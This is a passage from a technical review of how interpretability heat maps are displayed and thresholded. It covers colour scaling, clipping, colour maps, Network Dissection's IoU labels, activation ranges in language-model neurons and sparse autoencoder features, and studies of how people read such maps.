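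Scaling each saliency map by its own range also removes information about the absolute size of its values. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) compare two methods that estimate how much each pixel affects the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. They prove that if there are many classes and the model is almost certain of its answer, one method's values are nearly a constant multiple of the other's. They treat the methods as equivalent in that case because a constant factor doesn't change how the scaled map looks.

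That is right for the picture, but the factor can still carry information. By their formulas, the gradient of the loss shrinks in proportion as the total probability of the other classes falls. If this probability is spread evenly over those classes and falls from 1% to 0.1% while nothing else changes, every value in a gradient map shrinks to a tenth, but the picture looks the same.

### Clipping extreme values

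Suppose a map contains the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Scaled by their full range, they display as 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 1, so the first four look identical. With the limits set to 1 and 4, they display as 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 1. The differences among the first four become easy to see, but the 4 and the 100 now look identical.

The better version depends on what caused the value of 100. Language models produce very large activations at a few uninformative positions, often including the first token, and clipping these makes the map readable for the rest of the text. But if the 100 is the unit's response to the concept under study, clipping hides the size of that response, which is the most important information in the map.

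Gradient maps nearly always need clipping. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced a method of averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, reports that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average and that maps may come out almost entirely black if nobody caps them. It recommends a cap at the 99th percentile. Singla and colleagues describe the full recipe, which they use for every method they compare:

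1. Take the absolute value of each number.
2. Add up the values for the red, green and blue channels of each pixel.
3. Cap the results at their 99th percentile.
4. Rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so this recipe shows about 500 of them at full brightness, even if no pixel mattered much to the output.

The same percentile can have a very different effect on other kinds of map. In a 14 by 14 grid, a cap at the 99th percentile affects only about two cells. If a sparse autoencoder feature is active on fewer than 1% of tokens, the 99th percentile of its activations over a large text is zero. Both limits of the colour scale are then zero, so the formula divides by zero, and the software either fails or shows every active token in the same colour. Taking the percentile over only the non-zero activations makes more sense for such features.

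*Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter procedure from earlier work by Pan and colleagues. It raises all values below the 80th percentile to a common lower limit, caps all values above the 99th, and rescales the rest. Four fifths of every map is therefore dark, so even an attribution spread almost evenly over the image seems to occupy only a fifth of it.

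This affects how Li and colleagues judge the maps by eye, because they call a map faithful if it focuses on the target object and has a clear shape. Flattening the lower 80% removes faint attribution to the background, which helps any method look focused. It can't supply the object's shape, because high values scattered over the image remain scattered. The comparison between methods may therefore be fair if all of them get the same treatment. Li and colleagues also report numerical tests, which depend on the order of the pixels' values and not on their colours.

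A logarithmic scale is an alternative to clipping. Taking logarithms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 and rescaling them gives 0, 0.15, 0.24, 0.30 and 1. All five values are now distinct, but the gaps between them no longer match the original differences. A value of 50, for example, would become 0.85 and look close to 100. A logarithmic scale is appropriate when ratios matter more than differences, for instance when a unit's activations range over several orders of magnitude.

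But zero has no logarithm, and most activations of a sparse feature are zero. The usual solution is to add a small constant before taking the logarithm, but a smaller constant makes weak activations look stronger. If activations range from 0 to 100 and the colour scale runs from 0 to 1, an activation of 1 displays as 0.15 when the constant is 1 and as 0.50 when it is 0.01.

### Positive and negative values

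The output of a ReLU is never negative, so its activation map needs only a colour scale that starts at zero. Attributions can be positive or negative. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows some maps as absolute values and others with different colours for positive and negative importance. With absolute values, a region that counts against "beagle" can look the same as one that counts in favour. Absolute values also hide the sign changes in some saliency maps when researchers randomise the network's weights.

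Plain gradients may be better shown as absolute values, because their sign only indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. In a photograph of a black dog on snow, for example, darkening the dog's pixels might raise the score for "dog". Those pixels would then have negative gradients, and a two-colour map would show the dog in the colour for negative importance. A reader would probably take this to mean that the dog counted against the label. For integrated gradients and other estimates of contribution, the sign has the meaning readers expect, so it is usually worth showing.

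A colour image has three gradients per pixel, and the order of operations used to combine them affects the result. Suppose they are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1. Taking absolute values and then adding, as in the recipe above, gives 1.2. Adding first gives 0, so the pixel disappears from the map. The method of Simonyan and colleagues takes the largest absolute value, 0.6. The sum of 0 is correct for brightening all three colours equally, which would have almost no effect on the score. The 1.2 measures how strongly the score would respond if each colour changed in whichever direction raised it.

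Two-colour maps need zero in the middle of the scale. If the values run from −1 to 4 and the software uses this range, the neutral colour falls at 1.5, so a value of 1 gets a pale shade of the colour meant for negative values. Setting the limits to −4 and 4 corrects this, and −1 then appears at a quarter of the full negative strength.

Adebayo and colleagues rescale their maps to run from −1 to 1. They note that this can hide special properties of a method, such as the completeness of integrated gradients, which means that the map's values add up to the change in the model's output. They argue that rescaling doesn't affect how people perceive the maps, which may be true, but it does limit what people can work out from them. If the score for "beagle" rose by 10 in one photograph and by 0.1 in another, the two maps could look identical. Printing the total next to each map would restore this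 information.

### Multiplying the map by the input

Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value before displaying the result. Integrated gradients does the same with its average gradient when the baseline is a black image. The product usually looks sharper than the gradient alone, and researchers disagree about whether the sharpness comes from the model or from the photograph.

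The argument for multiplying the gradient by the input is clearest for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient with respect to an input is that input's weight, so the product is exactly what the input added to the score. *SmoothGrad* accepts that the multiplication makes sense if importance means a contribution to the total score. Singla and colleagues add that the product is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to the original form of layerwise relevance propagation, another attribution method.

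They nevertheless argue against multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, because it sharpens the picture artificially and helps only with images. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 at two pixels whose values are 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, and the ninefold difference comes entirely from the photograph. As *SmoothGrad* points out, an edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none, and a pixel with the value zero can never show up, so a black beetle could be invisible in the map.

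Adebayo and colleagues tested how much of a map's structure comes from the input by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of the gradient. The structure of the input dominated the product, especially for images that are mostly zero. For example, if an image shows a white digit on a black background, all products outside the digit are zero, so the map outlines the digit whatever the gradient is. Singla and colleagues report that existing methods failed in many cases once they removed the multiplication by the input.

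Much of the dispute is about whether zero means "nothing there". It does for a ReLU unit inside the network, which passes nothing on when its activation is zero, so multiplying its activation by the gradient is well justified. It doesn't for a photograph, where a black pixel is as much a part of the image as a white one. With a white baseline instead of a black one, integrated gradients would give the white pixels no credit and could give the beetle a lot. Researchers who display the product can show the gradient alone next to it, so that readers can see how much detail the multiplication added.

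### The choice of colours

The colour map can also distort the data. Lightness changes unevenly along a rainbow colour map, so equal steps in the data don't look equal. According to *The misuse of colour in science communication*, uneven colour maps can distort the data by more than 7% of the displayed variation. On a map of activations from 0 to 5, that would be more than 0.35. Kovesi (2016), in *How to Design Good Colour Maps*, reports that many colour maps have flat stretches that can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data range, and that others have jumps that create false features. He considers even steps in lightness the most important requirement for showing fine detail.

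*True colours or red herrings* used computer models of mechanical stress from palaeontology to measure how closely the colours in ten colour maps tracked the data. The table gives the scores for four of the maps as R² values, where 1 means that colour and stress correspond perfectly. Inferno and Viridis run evenly from dark to light, and Turbo is a smoother version of the rainbow.

| Setting | Inferno | Viridis | Rainbow | Turbo | Best of the ten |
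|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall stress | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.80 (Inferno) |
| Tension and compression | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.97 (YlGnBu) |
| Deuteranopia (a red-green colour blindness) | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.89 (Batlow) |
| Protanopia (another red-green colour blindness) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 (Viridis) |
| Greyscale | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.58 (Inferno) |

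The rainbow colour map did worse than most of the others, but no map was best in every case. The difference was small for tension and compression but very large in greyscale, where readers could get almost no information from a rainbow map.

These scores describe the colours and don't measure how well people read them. *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps* (2018) tested people on images of brain tissue drawn as coloured tubes. When people judged the average for a group of tubes, a rainbow of equally light colours didn't increase their average error, but it led to more overestimates, and the paper advises against it for such tasks. None of this research used heat maps of neural networks, so the size of the effects may differ there. The research still gives a good reason to choose a map that gets steadily lighter, such as the one Zhao and colleagues use, which runs from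 dark through red to bright yellow.

### Smoothing, enlargement and overlay

Plain gradient maps of images look speckled, so researchers often smooth them before adding colour. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this with fresh noise (50 times in one illustration) and averages the results. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses this technique to map how individual pixels in training images influence a model. It explains that gradients in ReLU networks can change sharply between images that look the same to a person, and that averaging filters out these fluctuations. But it says nobody knows whether the speckle is a flaw of the method or reflects something the model has learned. An averaged map describes the network's behaviour across similar images, so it can leave out real sensitivity to the exact image shown.

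Activation maps and Grad-CAM maps have fewer values than the photograph they cover has pixels. To enlarge a 14 by 14 grid, software can either repeat each value over a block of 16 by 16 pixels or interpolate between the centres of neighbouring cells. If one cell is 0 and the next is 1, interpolation shows 0.5 at the border between them, a value the network never computed.

Interpolation turns a single active cell surrounded by zeros into a soft spot 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. The spot covers four times the area of the cell's own block and reaches full strength only at its centre. A rainbow colour map also adds coloured rings that can look like outlines. Drawing each cell as a block is uglier but shows the real resolution. Interpolation is fine for showing roughly where the activity is if the caption states the grid size.

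An overlay then mixes the colours of the map with those of the photograph. At 50% opacity, each displayed colour is the average of the two. If the photograph has a red value of 1 on the beagle's white muzzle and 0 on its black nose, a map value of 0.8 at both points is displayed as 0.9 on the muzzle and 0.4 on the nose. The same activation looks different because of the dog's colouring. Making the map more opaque reduces this effect but makes the photograph harder to see.

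*Feature Accentuation* uses the normalised map as the image's opacity, so the image is fully visible where the values are high and hidden where they are low. This draws attention to the active regions, but a reader can't check what the unit ignored. Zhao and colleagues, who studied how display settings affect people's judgements of saliency maps, placed the original photograph next to each map. This takes more space but lets the reader see the whole image.

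### What the caption must state

Public tools for viewing language-model features don't always make the colour scale easy to find. Neuronpedia, for example, has pages showing each feature's top activations. On its page for a colour-related feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the configuration list includes the dataset and the number of prompts (24,576, of 128 tokens each), but not the colour scale. A reader can't tell from the list whether equally deep shades in two excerpts, or on two features' pages, represent equal activations.

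A caption should let a reader turn a colour back into a number. For the ear channel in the beagle photograph, it might read:

> This map shows the activation of one channel after ReLU, on a 14 by 14 grid enlarged by interpolation. The colour scale is linear from 0 to 5, where 5 is the 99th percentile of this channel's non-zero activations on 50,000 photographs. Three cells exceed 5 and have the same colour as 5; the highest is 7.2. The colours come from the inferno colour map, at 50% opacity.

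A colour bar can show the limits and the colours, but it usually doesn't show how the limits were chosen or how many values lie beyond them, so the caption has to include both. If a figure has several panels, the caption also has to indicate whether they share a scale. If the scale is logarithmic, the caption should give any constant added before taking logarithms.

Saliency maps need some further details:

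- the output that the map is about, such as the score for "beagle", and the baseline if the method uses one
- whether the values are absolute or signed, and how the three colour channels were combined
- whether the map includes multiplication by the input
- the amount of noise and the number of copies, if the map is an average over noisy images

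## Cutting activations at a threshold

Many figures have no colour scale. They show only the part of an image where a unit's activation exceeds a threshold and leave the rest dark. Unlike clipping the highest values, this hides the low ones. The visible region has a crisp outline, which software can compare with the outlines of dogs, wheels or patches of grass in labelled images. This lets researchers name thousands of units automatically, but a unit's name can change when they move the threshold.

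### How Network Dissection names a unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out the best-known procedure of this kind. They assembled a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most of these, the labels show exactly which pixels belong to the concept. The procedure for each channel is as follows:

1. Run every image in Broden through the network and record the channel's activation at every position in its grid.
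2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel whose enlarged value reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the channel's mask.
5. Compute how well the masks overlap with each concept's labelled pixels.
6. Name the channel after the concept with the best overlap, and count it as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

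The score is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two regions share by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the mask of channel $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$. If a mask and a concept each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. If they share only 8, the IoU is 8/192, or 0.042, which is just enough for the channel to count as a detector of the concept.

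Each channel gets its own threshold, set to keep the same share of activations in every channel, however weak they are. On a 14 by 14 grid, keeping 0.5% leaves about one cell per image on average, though a selective channel will have many in a few images and none in most.

The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. Suppose the threshold is 4, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and one cell has an activation of 5 while its neighbours are at 0. After interpolation, the value stays above 4 only within about 3 pixels of the cell's centre, so the mask is a dot. If the activation were 50, the mask would be 29 pixels wide and would extend into the neighbouring cells, even though their activation is 0. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) uses the same 0.5% but applies the threshold before interpolating, so activations of 5 and 50 would produce the same mask.

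To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether the name described most of them. Among units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, 71% of the automatic names passed, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Because the raters saw only the most active regions, the test didn't measure whether the names fit weaker activations.

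Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In BERT, by contrast, random directions looked as meaningful as single neurons. The networks are very different, but the measure may also explain part of the contrast. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which extended the work, shows a random mixture that looks like a consistent head detector in its top images. Over the whole dataset, its IoU was lower than that of the best single channel for heads, which the top images alone didn't reveal.

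### One unit with three names

Suppose a channel has these activations at ten positions in a photograph of a beagle:

9, 7, 4, 3, 3.5, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0

Concept A, the dog's head, covers positions 1–4; concept B, its ear, covers 1–2; and concept C, the whole dog, covers 1–8. At a threshold of 2.5, the mask covers positions 1–5. The mask and the head share four positions and together cover five, so the IoU for A is 4/5, or 0.8. The table gives the scores at this and other thresholds.

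| Threshold | Positions on | A (head) | B (ear) | C (dog) | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1–2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | B |
| 3.75 | 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.38 | A |
| 3.25 | 1–3 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A |
| 2.5 | 1–5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 | A |
| 1.5 | 1–6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 | C |
| 0.5 | 1–8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | C |

The channel is a perfect ear detector at a threshold of 6 and a perfect dog detector at 0.5. A researcher who tried only one of these thresholds would see a perfect score and have no reason to doubt the name "ear detector" or "dog detector".

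Two thresholds close together can also give quite different scores. The score for the head falls from 0.75 to 0.60 and then rises to 0.80 as the threshold drops, because position 5, on the dog's neck, is slightly more active than position 4, on its head.

### Tight and loose thresholds in real networks

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the threshold matters for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They varied the share of activations kept, from 0.25% to 4%. At looser thresholds, more channels were labelled as detecting colours, textures and large regions. Below 0.5%, they found fewer object detectors because the masks missed some objects. The best labels for two channels were "painting" and "horse" at a tight threshold, but "brown" for both at looser ones.

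They defend the tight threshold by saying that it shows what is specific to each channel. This is a good reason if the aim is to tell channels apart, since "brown" doesn't distinguish the painting channel from the horse channel. But "brown" may be the better description of what makes either channel respond at all. Someone who knows the horse channel only as "horse" would be surprised to see it respond to a wooden table.

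Some of the shift towards general concepts is due to arithmetic. Two regions of different sizes can't have an IoU higher than the smaller area divided by the larger. If a concept covers 0.1% of all pixels and the mask covers 4%, the IoU can't exceed 0.025, even if the channel is active on every instance of the concept. A loose threshold therefore limits the scores of rare concepts regardless of how the channel behaves. Tight thresholds limit the scores of common concepts in the same way. If the mask covers 0.5% of pixels, the IoU for a colour that covers 20% can't exceed 0.025.

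The usual score also pools all the images, which hides how often an image has no activation above the threshold. Take two photographs of dogs, with 100 dog pixels in each. One channel marks all 100 in the first photograph and none in the second, while another marks 50 in each. Both have a pooled IoU of 100/200, or 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU of each image separately, using the best single channel for each concept, and found scores of 0 for many images that contained the concept, often because no activation passed the threshold.

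A concept can also be matched to a combination of channels by learning a weight for each channel's thresholded map. In AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. So even when a channel is aptly named for a concept, other channels often carry more information about it.

### How much does an IoU of 0.04 prove?

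The 0.5% cut-off determines which pixels are marked, and the 0.04 cut-off determines which channels count as detectors. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticises the 0.04 cut-off, pointing out that Bau and colleagues don't explain why they chose it and that even the best examples they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the most interpretable network by their measure, meet even this cut-off. Up to 37 of its units match the single concept "airplane".

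Bau and colleagues state that their qualitative results are "insensitive to the IoU threshold". They report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors, but the ranking of the networks stays stable. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't answer Freiesleben's objection to calling a particular channel an airplane detector, because the ranking could be stable even if every network's detectors were poor.

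The scores are low partly because the threshold is so strict. If airplanes covered 2% of all pixels, a mask covering 0.5% could score at most 0.25, even with every marked pixel on an airplane. A score of 0.04 is also well above chance, since marking 0.5% of pixels at random would give an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 for any concept. But this comparison favors the method, because the procedure picks the best of many concepts, and real activations come in clumps that may follow simple features such as brightness.

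IoU alone can't show whether a mask is too small or in the wrong place. An IoU of 0.25 could mean that the mask lies entirely on airplanes but covers only a quarter of their area, or that it covers them completely along with three times as much area of other things. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measure the two kinds of error separately. When they applied Network Dissection to a ResNet18 trained on places, on average only 14% of a unit's mask lay within the concept the unit was named after, and the mask covered 15% of that concept. The 14% figure supports Freiesleben's doubts more directly than the IoU does, because a tight threshold can explain why a mask misses most of a concept, but not why most of the mask lies outside it.

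### Naming each range of activation

La Rosa and colleagues argue that a single tight threshold gives only a partial view of a unit. They keep the lower activations and use K-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, to sort all of a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters. The lowest and highest values in each cluster set the limits of a range, and the mask for that range contains only the positions whose activations fall within it.

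The method then searches for the best label for each range. A label can combine up to three concepts with "or", "and" and "and not", as in an earlier method by Mu and Andreas that examined only the top 0.5% of activations. Trying every combination would take too long, so the search extends the most promising labels one concept at a time. It uses quick estimates of the IoU to skip the rest, which cut the time per unit from over an hour to less than two minutes.

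On the last layer of the ResNet18, the average IoU was 0.05 for Network Dissection, 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method and 0.15 for the new one. The averages for the separate ranges show where the improvement comes from:

| Range | IoU | Marked area inside the label | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
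| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The highest range barely improves on the earlier method, and most of the gain comes from the two lowest ranges. The labels in those two ranges are often combinations like "black or blue or grey", and the same few turn up for many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind. They call these default labels because the search returns them when activations are random. If a mask covers a random third of all pixels and a label covers half of them, the IoU is already 0.25, so the 0.27 in the lowest range is no evidence that units detect anything in that range.

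The higher ranges better support the paper's main claim that neurons recognise different concepts at different activation levels. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had unrelated labels, including windmill, closet and amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found by looking only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements are subjective. The 85% may also be too high if it includes units whose only unrelated label is a default one.

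They argue that mask size can't explain why labels change with the threshold, since ranges of equal size at the top and bottom get different kinds of label. This shows that size isn't the whole explanation. But the lowest activations mostly get default labels, so the contrast could be between recognising a concept and recognising nothing. Ranges 3, 4 and 5 have almost no default labels, so comparing them is more informative.

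Enlarging the maps by interpolation may also create some of the apparent structure. La Rosa and colleagues observe that lower activations often lie around the objects that higher activations detect. Interpolation adds intermediate values around an active cell, and these fall on whatever surrounds the object. The middle range could therefore get a label such as "sky" or "road" even if the channel never had an intermediate activation there. Repeating the analysis with each cell enlarged into a block of a single value would show how much of the effect remains without interpolation.

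The layer studied in DenseNet161 can have negative activations. In that layer, 95% of units had a default label in the middle range, which contained the values near zero, and only 5% had one in the lowest range, which held the most negative values. A threshold that keeps only the highest activations would miss whatever inputs produce those negative values.

Lower activations also matter to the model's output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that inputs causing lower activations are often very different from those causing the highest ones. The paper proposes describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of giving it one name.

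### Thresholds in language models

A similar debate has begun about language models. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, give each concept its own range of a neuron's activation. They collect the neuron's activations on all texts about the concept, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and set the range to

$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

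where $\tau$ controls how wide it is. Their examples include neuron 1525 of Llama-3.2-3B on news articles from four sections: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Texts near the middle of the neuron's range were about computer chips. Near the upper end, technology mixed with business, as in a story about subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Near the lower end, the topics included genetically altered marathon runners and sending ballots by e-mail.

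To test whether the ranges are useful, the researchers suppressed activations only within a concept's range and compared this with suppressing the whole neuron. The narrower intervention did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts, and up to 14 points less in Llama. But it also changes fewer activations, so some reduction in damage is likely even if the ranges are poorly chosen. Suppressing the same number of activations in a randomly placed range would be a useful comparison.

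The ranges can overlap. If business texts have a mean activation of 1 and technology texts a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $\tau = 2$ gives ranges of 0–2 and 1–3, and an activation of 1.5 falls in both. Haider and colleagues found that concepts overlapped substantially in early layers, and more in neurons that responded weakly than in those that responded most strongly. A difference between a neuron's average activations for four news sections also doesn't show that the neuron has four separate roles, because a neuron that responds to the word "company" would produce such a difference too.

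Sparse autoencoder features also respond to different content at different activation levels. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, while activations between 1.58 and 2.02 were on text about international conflict more broadly. Another feature activated most strongly on the Space Shuttle. At lower levels, it also activated on "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with one of the shuttles. Each feature seems to represent one concept that gets vaguer at lower activations, rather than several separate concepts. If so, its name would be wrong at low activations but would still indicate the general subject.

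Some autoencoders have a built-in threshold, such as the JumpReLU type, in which each feature outputs zero unless its activation exceeds a learned gate. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) counts every feature that passes its gate as on, and checks how many only just pass. In layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its gate, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their gates. Small changes to the gates would therefore leave most of these features on. This doesn't show that a feature means the same thing just above its gate as it does far above it.

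A threshold can also make a method look better than it is. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) interprets each feature using only the excerpts on which its activation exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold improved the interpretation scores, even though the features were the same. At the threshold used for all methods, a rival method that combines activations from several layers kept only about 200 features, and the paper acknowledges that this may not reflect the rival's real ability. Comparing methods at the same percentile of their activations would avoid the problem of their different scales, but a single percentile could still favour one of them.

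### How to run and report a threshold sweep

A threshold sweep repeats the naming procedure at several thresholds. It needs little extra computing because the activations are already saved and only the masks change. The researcher should choose the thresholds before seeing any names. For a convolutional channel, the strongest 0.25%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% of activations would cover the range that Zhou and colleagues tested.

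Examining the bands between thresholds also helps, because a mask for everything above a low threshold still contains the strongest activations, which can hide what the weak ones respond to. In the beagle example, the head still scores 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5, but the positions with activations between 0.5 and 2.5 (6, 7 and 8) are all off the head.

At each threshold, and for each band, the researcher records:

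- the best label and the runner-up, with their IoU scores
- the share of the marked area inside the best label, and the share of the label's area that is marked
- the share of images containing the concept in which nothing passes the threshold
- the share of marked positions within 10% of the threshold.

Choosing a label on one half of the images and scoring it on the other half guards against labels that fit by luck. Fong and Vedaldi split their images this way. To estimate the score expected by chance, a researcher can pair each mask with the labels of a different, randomly chosen image and repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best label. This keeps the number and shape of the marked regions, so it gives a fairer baseline than scattered pixels. It also shows how much a loose threshold raises the score by itself.

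Interpreting the results takes judgement as well as a score. If the ear channel's best label is "ear" at thresholds from 0.25% to 1%, "head" at 2% and "dog" at 4%, each label names a part of the next, and "responds most strongly to ears, and more weakly to the rest of the dog" is a fair summary. If the labels are "ear", "handbag" and "brown", no single name is adequate, and the report should give each label with its range of thresholds. A change from "ear" at an IoU of 0.11 to "muzzle" at 0.12 may just be noise, so the runner-up label matters too.

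The figure should also include examples from across the range. Fong and Vedaldi ranked the images of a concept by IoU, left out those that scored zero, and showed one from each tenth of the rest. For dogs and airplanes, the best single channels' masks made sense only in the upper tenths, although the same channels' top images looked convincing.

A figure of one photograph should give the threshold as both an activation and a percentile, and identify the activations used to calculate the percentile. To illustrate the prediction for a single image, Zhou and colleagues use the top fifth of the activations in that image's map instead of the top 0.5% over the dataset. A threshold based on a single map can make a very weak response look strong, as can a colour scale based on that map's range.

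## What people infer from a heat map

Someone who studies a map of the ear channel in the beagle photograph could learn to see correctly where the map is bright and how bright, to predict whether the channel will respond to a new photograph, such as one of a spaniel, or to predict what label the classifier will give. Being good at one of these doesn't make a person good at the others, and researchers have mostly tested them separately. People predict a unit's response well from good examples, but saliency maps have helped them much less reliably to predict a model's output.

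### Judging whether a map fits an object

Zhao and colleagues studied how the way a saliency map is drawn affects whether people judge that it fits an object. They computed Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 on photographs with known object outlines and drew them as masks that show only the area above a threshold, as contour lines that join points of equal value, and as heat maps. Ninety people, 30 for each style, each judged maps for 60 photographs. For each photograph, they saw nine versions of one map, with different thresholds or colour limits, and selected every version they thought captured the object. The instructions were to check that the bright area covered most of the object, stayed mostly inside it, and included its most characteristic parts.

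The style of display had no significant effect by itself, but it changed how steeply approval rose with the true overlap between map and object, measured as IoU. For each rise of 0.1 in IoU, people approved about 0.85 more of the nine versions with contours, 0.80 more with heat maps, and 0.44 more with masks, probably because shading lets people discount the weaker parts of a map. For one photograph of a polar bear, a participant approved six of the nine heat maps, apparently ignoring a dimmer area around the bear, while another approved only three of the nine masks. Contours and heat maps didn't differ significantly, though people reported that contours took more effort.

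People were also more forgiving of maps that cover too much than too little, although both errors can give the same IoU. They approved an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered too much, and 2.4 when it covered too little. This favours methods that produce broad, soft patches, regardless of which parts of the image the model used.

Nearly two-valued maps, in which most areas are either very bright or very dark, also tended to get more approval, especially among maps that covered too much. The nine-version grid may explain this more than a taste for crisp pictures does. A nearly two-valued map looks much the same at every setting, so a person who approves one version will probably approve most of the others. A map with many intermediate values may fit the object at only a few settings.

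The lower limit of the colour scale mattered most when the team predicted which individual heat maps participants would approve. A designer can raise this limit to make an overly broad map seem to fit the object. Seeing nine versions together also gave participants context that readers of a published figure usually lack. In early trials that showed one version at a time, answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps.

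All of these judgements are about how well a map aligns with an object, not how faithful it is to the model. Zhao and colleagues chose this task to keep people's expectations about the model from affecting the results. In their example, a map fits a beagle well although the model predicts "grass". *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the resulting mistake as confirmation bias. People see a map highlight the object, conclude that the network uses the object, and judge the method correct, although the network may rely on something else.

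### Reading coloured words

When people judge the importance of words from a heat map over text, the words themselves affect how they read the colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each from online reviews. They coloured the words at random and asked how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model", on a scale from 1 to 7, collecting 7,500 ratings.

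Because the colours were random, they didn't reflect any model's reasoning, and the ratings had no correct values. But a word's length was unrelated to its colour, so if people consistently rated long words differently from short ones, the difference had to come from the readers.

People rated short words as less important. This may be because all characters had the same width, so a ten-letter word had five times the coloured area of a two-letter word in the same shade. Word length also affected ratings in a German fact-checking version of the study and in an English version that used real integrated-gradients scores instead of random ones.

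Other influences on the ratings are harder to explain by eyesight. Participants gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment. They knew that the model was supposed to classify the sentiment of reviews, so they may have expected a word like "great" to matter and let this affect how they read its colour. They also gave higher ratings in short sentences, and their ratings depended on capitalisation, grammatical role, the word's position and how far they had got through the experiment. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports that neighbouring words also affect how people rate a word.

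Bar charts removed the effect of word length, but they take more space than shading. Schuff and colleagues also used their statistical model of the ratings to adjust the colours in advance. This reduced the drift during the experiment, but the correction depends on the people who supplied the ratings. For a single important comparison, printing the two numbers would avoid these problems.

The experiment was about saliency, but the shaded text that researchers use to show where sparse autoencoder features are active probably has similar effects. If a feature is equally active on "to" and "international", the longer word will have far more colour. A reader could easily decide that the feature is about foreign affairs.

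### Predicting what activates a channel

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether examples of what activates a channel in InceptionV1 help people predict the channel's response to new photographs. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs also strongly activated the channel, so guessing would be right half the time.

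Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when the examples were natural photographs and in 82% when they were synthetic images. With no examples, they were close to chance, so the new photographs alone did not reveal the answer. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural examples.

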